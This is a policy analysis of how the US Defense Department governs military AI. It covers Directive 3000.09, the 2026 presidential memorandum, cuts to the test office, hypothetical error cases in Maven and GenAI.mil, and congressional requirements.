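In February 2020 Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, adopted five ethical principles for AI. Staff must use appropriate judgement and remain responsible for the technology ("responsible"), take steps to reduce unintended bias ("equitable"), and understand how a system works and where its data came from ("traceable"). Each system must have defined uses and be tested for them throughout its life ("reliable"). People must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways ("governable").

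The principles cover chatbots as well as weapons, but they set no maximum error rate. CDAO stated on the *Responsible AI* page of its old website that it does "not develop or deploy AI capabilities unless they are aligned" with the principles. Outsiders would need the assessments of individual systems to check that claim.

The reliability principle is easier to apply to Maven than to GenAI.mil. Testers can measure how often a Maven recognition model finds a missile launcher in a set of images. Staff use GenAI.mil for almost any unclassified desk work, so nobody can draw up a complete list of uses to test.

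### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved in January 2023 to replace a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

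Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test them under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Fully autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before troops receive them. A working group that includes the CDAO and the independent test office supports these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

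Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, as are some supervised defences, such as guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version of the policy added a flowchart and more explanation but no major new limits.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. In June 2026 a defense official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but that was not the policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the 2012 version. The directive's current definition of autonomous weapons includes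 those that choose targets on their own. The official may have been describing how units use their weapons in practice.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no fixed meaning either. American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds to decide, while officers planning a strike on a bridge may have days. This flexibility is sensible, but proving afterwards that someone used too little judgment is hard as a result.

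Just Security gives an example that could apply to the office's Swarm Forge drones. A commander sends a swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. It is unclear whether the commander's approval to attack the formation allows the drones to hunt for its tanks one by one, and whether the commander would be responsible if they then attacked an unlawful target.

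The directive probably does not cover the Maven Smart System, which helps people choose targets but carries no weapons. The Washington think tank CNAS explains in its annotated edition (2023) that the directive covers armed systems but not unarmed ones such as surveillance drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Agent Network, whose AI agents will propose military options to commanders, raises the same problem. GenAI.mil and the War Data Platform are even further from the directive's definitions.

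Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply the directive to the weapons it does cover. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not say whether it had reviewed any autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers. It also noted that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

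### The update Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while America's competitors kept building autonomous weapons. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published an update by early December.

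Trump also called for rigorous testing and said that commanders and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable". He gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to send the White House standard methods for testing national security AI. They are to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so the public may never see some of them.

The memorandum replaced one that President Biden signed in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The new memorandum reversed several oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The civil liberties group EPIC accused Trump of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing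 Guardrails on AI* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that he had promised "rigorous oversight" without saying who would do it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to more civilian harm and more friendly fire against American troops. Gallego (2026) feared that an enemy might trigger such accidents by manipulating systems the military had rushed into use. An ally might then withdraw American forces' access to its bases or airspace. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations, a risk that extends to software like Maven. He wanted answers by 26 June and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS that month.

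Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys, but he thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal warned that officials can reinterpret or waive a directive without asking Congress.

### The law of war and security approval

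The law of war applies whatever software an officer uses, and its duties fall on people. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions to check what they are attacking, and not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, interprets American policy to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system.

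The law sets no minimum accuracy for software. Commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an honest mistake after careful checks is not necessarily a violation. A commander who ignores a warning that the information is out of date has a much weaker defence.

Security authorisation is about protecting the system and its data. GenAI.mil's IL5 approval means the department considers it secure enough to hold sensitive unclassified files, but a model can meet every security requirement and still invent a regulation or get a sum wrong. Likewise, the approval that lets Maven run on military networks doesn't certify that its object labels are correct.

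### What the office built, and what is left of it

The CDAO tried to turn the ethical principles into working procedures. The department's 2022 responsible AI strategy set out 64 lines of effort, and one of the main results was the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the office released in November 2023. The toolkit drew on worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, according to ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (2023).

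The toolkit is a website that guides a project team through assessments at each stage of developing an AI tool. Before a recognition model reaches an operations centre, for example, the team training it might record which climates its images came from, what could go wrong in other climates and who would notice if its accuracy fell. The toolkit was voluntary, so a team in a hurry could skip it.

In December 2024 the office added a toolkit for generative AI. It also published frameworks for planning tests of AI systems. Through its Continuous Bounty project, the office invited outside hackers to look for flaws in its systems at any time, rather than only during a fixed contest, according to CDAO posts from 2023. This helps find security holes, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot gives false answers.

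The office's Responsible AI Division maintained the toolkit. For fiscal 2025 and 2026, the division planned trials of the toolkit and new tools for testing safety and performance, according to budget text in HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*. It then intended to transfer important parts of its work to other directorates and organisations.

Staff cuts disrupted the office during the same period. It closed the directorate of its chief technology officer, a post that "no longer exists or manages resources", according to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop. Some vacancies in responsible AI may reflect the planned handover rather than a loss of interest, but the office has not named who took over the work. The toolkit was still on the office's website in September 2025. Since the site's redesign in November 2026, the office does not appear to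 have said whether anyone still maintains the toolkit.

Andrew Mapes described the office's new focus on execution to Federal News Network. This is a reasonable priority for an office that used to miss deadlines, but it also makes an independent check on its products more important.

### The independent test office

Congress created the post of Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because the military services were evaluating the weapons they wanted to buy. The director oversees tests in which ordinary troops use a system under conditions that resemble combat, and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. These tests can reveal problems that a developer's tests miss, such as operators who stop reading warnings because there are too many.

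In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds in its fiscal 2027 budget request.

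Under Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, the Barrier Removal Board can also waive testing rules not set by law, because he considered delay more dangerous than imperfect AI. His concern about old procedures was reasonable, since rules written for a new aircraft every twenty years are poorly suited to software that changes every few weeks. Delay can also get troops killed if it leaves them with worse tools.

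Software that is updated often has to be tested more often, and that takes people. An updated recognition model may get better at desert images and worse at snow images, and a tester has to run it on both to find out. The department could have replaced slow tests with frequent, partly automated ones and delivered updates sooner. Waiving a test also saves time, but problems the test would have found may go unnoticed.

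### A false figure in a GenAI.mil document

Suppose a Marine sergeant asks GenAI.mil to summarise supply documents for a briefing, and the model writes that a unit has 1,200 batteries when the source lists 120. Hegseth ordered users to verify all output before using it, so she should catch the mistake. If she misses it, the officer who approves her briefing should notice.

Marine Corps rules make the sergeant responsible for the briefing and the officer responsible for any decision based on it. Google or OpenAI would not be accountable to the unit that runs out of batteries, though the department could complain to its supplier. The public would probably hear nothing about it.

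Making users responsible works for a number they can check in a minute, but less well for errors spread across many users. If a new version of the model misreads the same type of table in thousands of documents, each user sees at most a few mistakes and may blame their own prompt. Only the CDAO and the supplier could see the pattern, and they would need a simple way for users to report errors and someone to read the reports. The office could then publish the number of confirmed errors after each update without revealing anyone's documents.

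### A wrong label in Maven

Suppose a Maven model labels a fuel truck as a missile launcher. The analyst should catch the mistake by comparing the video with other evidence. If the analyst accepts the label, the staff who confirm targets, the lawyers who advise them and the commander who approves the strike all have a chance to stop it.

This checking is still needed when a model scores well in tests. Suppose a model finds 90% of launchers and mislabels only 1% of trucks as launchers. If drones film 10 launchers and 5,000 trucks, the model will mark nine launchers correctly and 50 trucks wrongly, so about 85% of its alerts will be false. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever real targets are rare. To judge the model, a commander needs to know how often its alerts are right in that area, and officials have not published such figures for Maven.

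The commander who approved the strike would answer for it under the law of war, and an analyst who carelessly skipped a required check could face discipline. The defense official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command must make sure any use of an AI tool is lawful, and that this responsibility does not lie "within the software itself". The model's developer and the Maven program's manager are not part of that chain, though either could have known that the model performed badly on trucks. An investigation that looked only at the strike could therefore punish the last person who relied on the label and leave the model in use.

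If the truck's driver were a civilian, his family would have little recourse in American courts, because federal law bars claims over the military's combat activities in wartime. The department can make voluntary payments to the family and might publish a summary of its investigation, but the school strike in Minab showed that publication can take many months or may not happen at all.

### A bad record in the War Data Platform

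Suppose a depot's database lists 40 missiles as ready to use when they are under repair. The War Data Platform copies the record, and an AI agent gives a planner a total of 340 available missiles instead of 300. An automatic check would not catch the error, because 40 is a plausible number. The depot should catch it when it counts its stock, and the planner might catch it by calling the depot before relying on the total.

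The CDAO holds that whoever owns the source database is responsible for its accuracy. That is fair if a depot miscounts its missiles. But the CDAO would be at fault if the depot's record was right and the platform lost the field that marked the missiles as under repair. The two organisations would need a written agreement to settle such cases, and the inspector general found that 78 systems had no such agreement.

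The public would most likely learn of this kind of error from an audit, perhaps years later and without the depot's name. Financial auditors might find the 40 missiles if they visited. But the missiles exist and belong to the department, so the count would still be correct for accounting purposes even though it had misled the planner.

### What Congress has required

Congress has so far mostly asked the Pentagon for information. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to tell the defense committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. If Hegseth has updated the directive, those committees should know, even if the public doesn't. The same act ordered the CDAO to set up a bug bounty for the large AI models the department uses. The act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports on lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved or deployed.

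The act for fiscal 2026 added a requirement to report waivers under the weapons directive. It also requires the department to form a team by June 2026 to develop common standards for assessing AI models in general. Those standards could help with GenAI.mil and Maven, which the directive doesn't cover.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved much more detailed rules in its draft act for fiscal 2027. Most came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets, according to Liang. The committee also proposed a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

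NOTUS noted that the draft still did not specify what human judgement should look like. The committee would require controls and records that make judgement possible, but a commander who had them all could still approve a target after a glance. The repository may be more useful. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because these are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. Reports of wrong labels that analysts caught in time would be equally valuable to Maven's developers.

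The committee would also make the independent test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against enemies who adapt. The office would have to do this with half its former staff and, if Congress agreed to the Pentagon's request, a third of its budget. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has sections on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, and provides for a test and evaluation repository. It had not yet become law.

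Government auditors have mostly studied how the office organises its work, including its collaboration on responsible AI, rather than how often its systems are wrong. The inspector general's audit of Advana came closest to testing one of the three programs, but it examined controls on the data rather than the accuracy of individual records. Congress could ask the GAO to review Maven's classified test results and publish an unclassified summary, including whether anyone had measured the system's error rate before the war with Iran.
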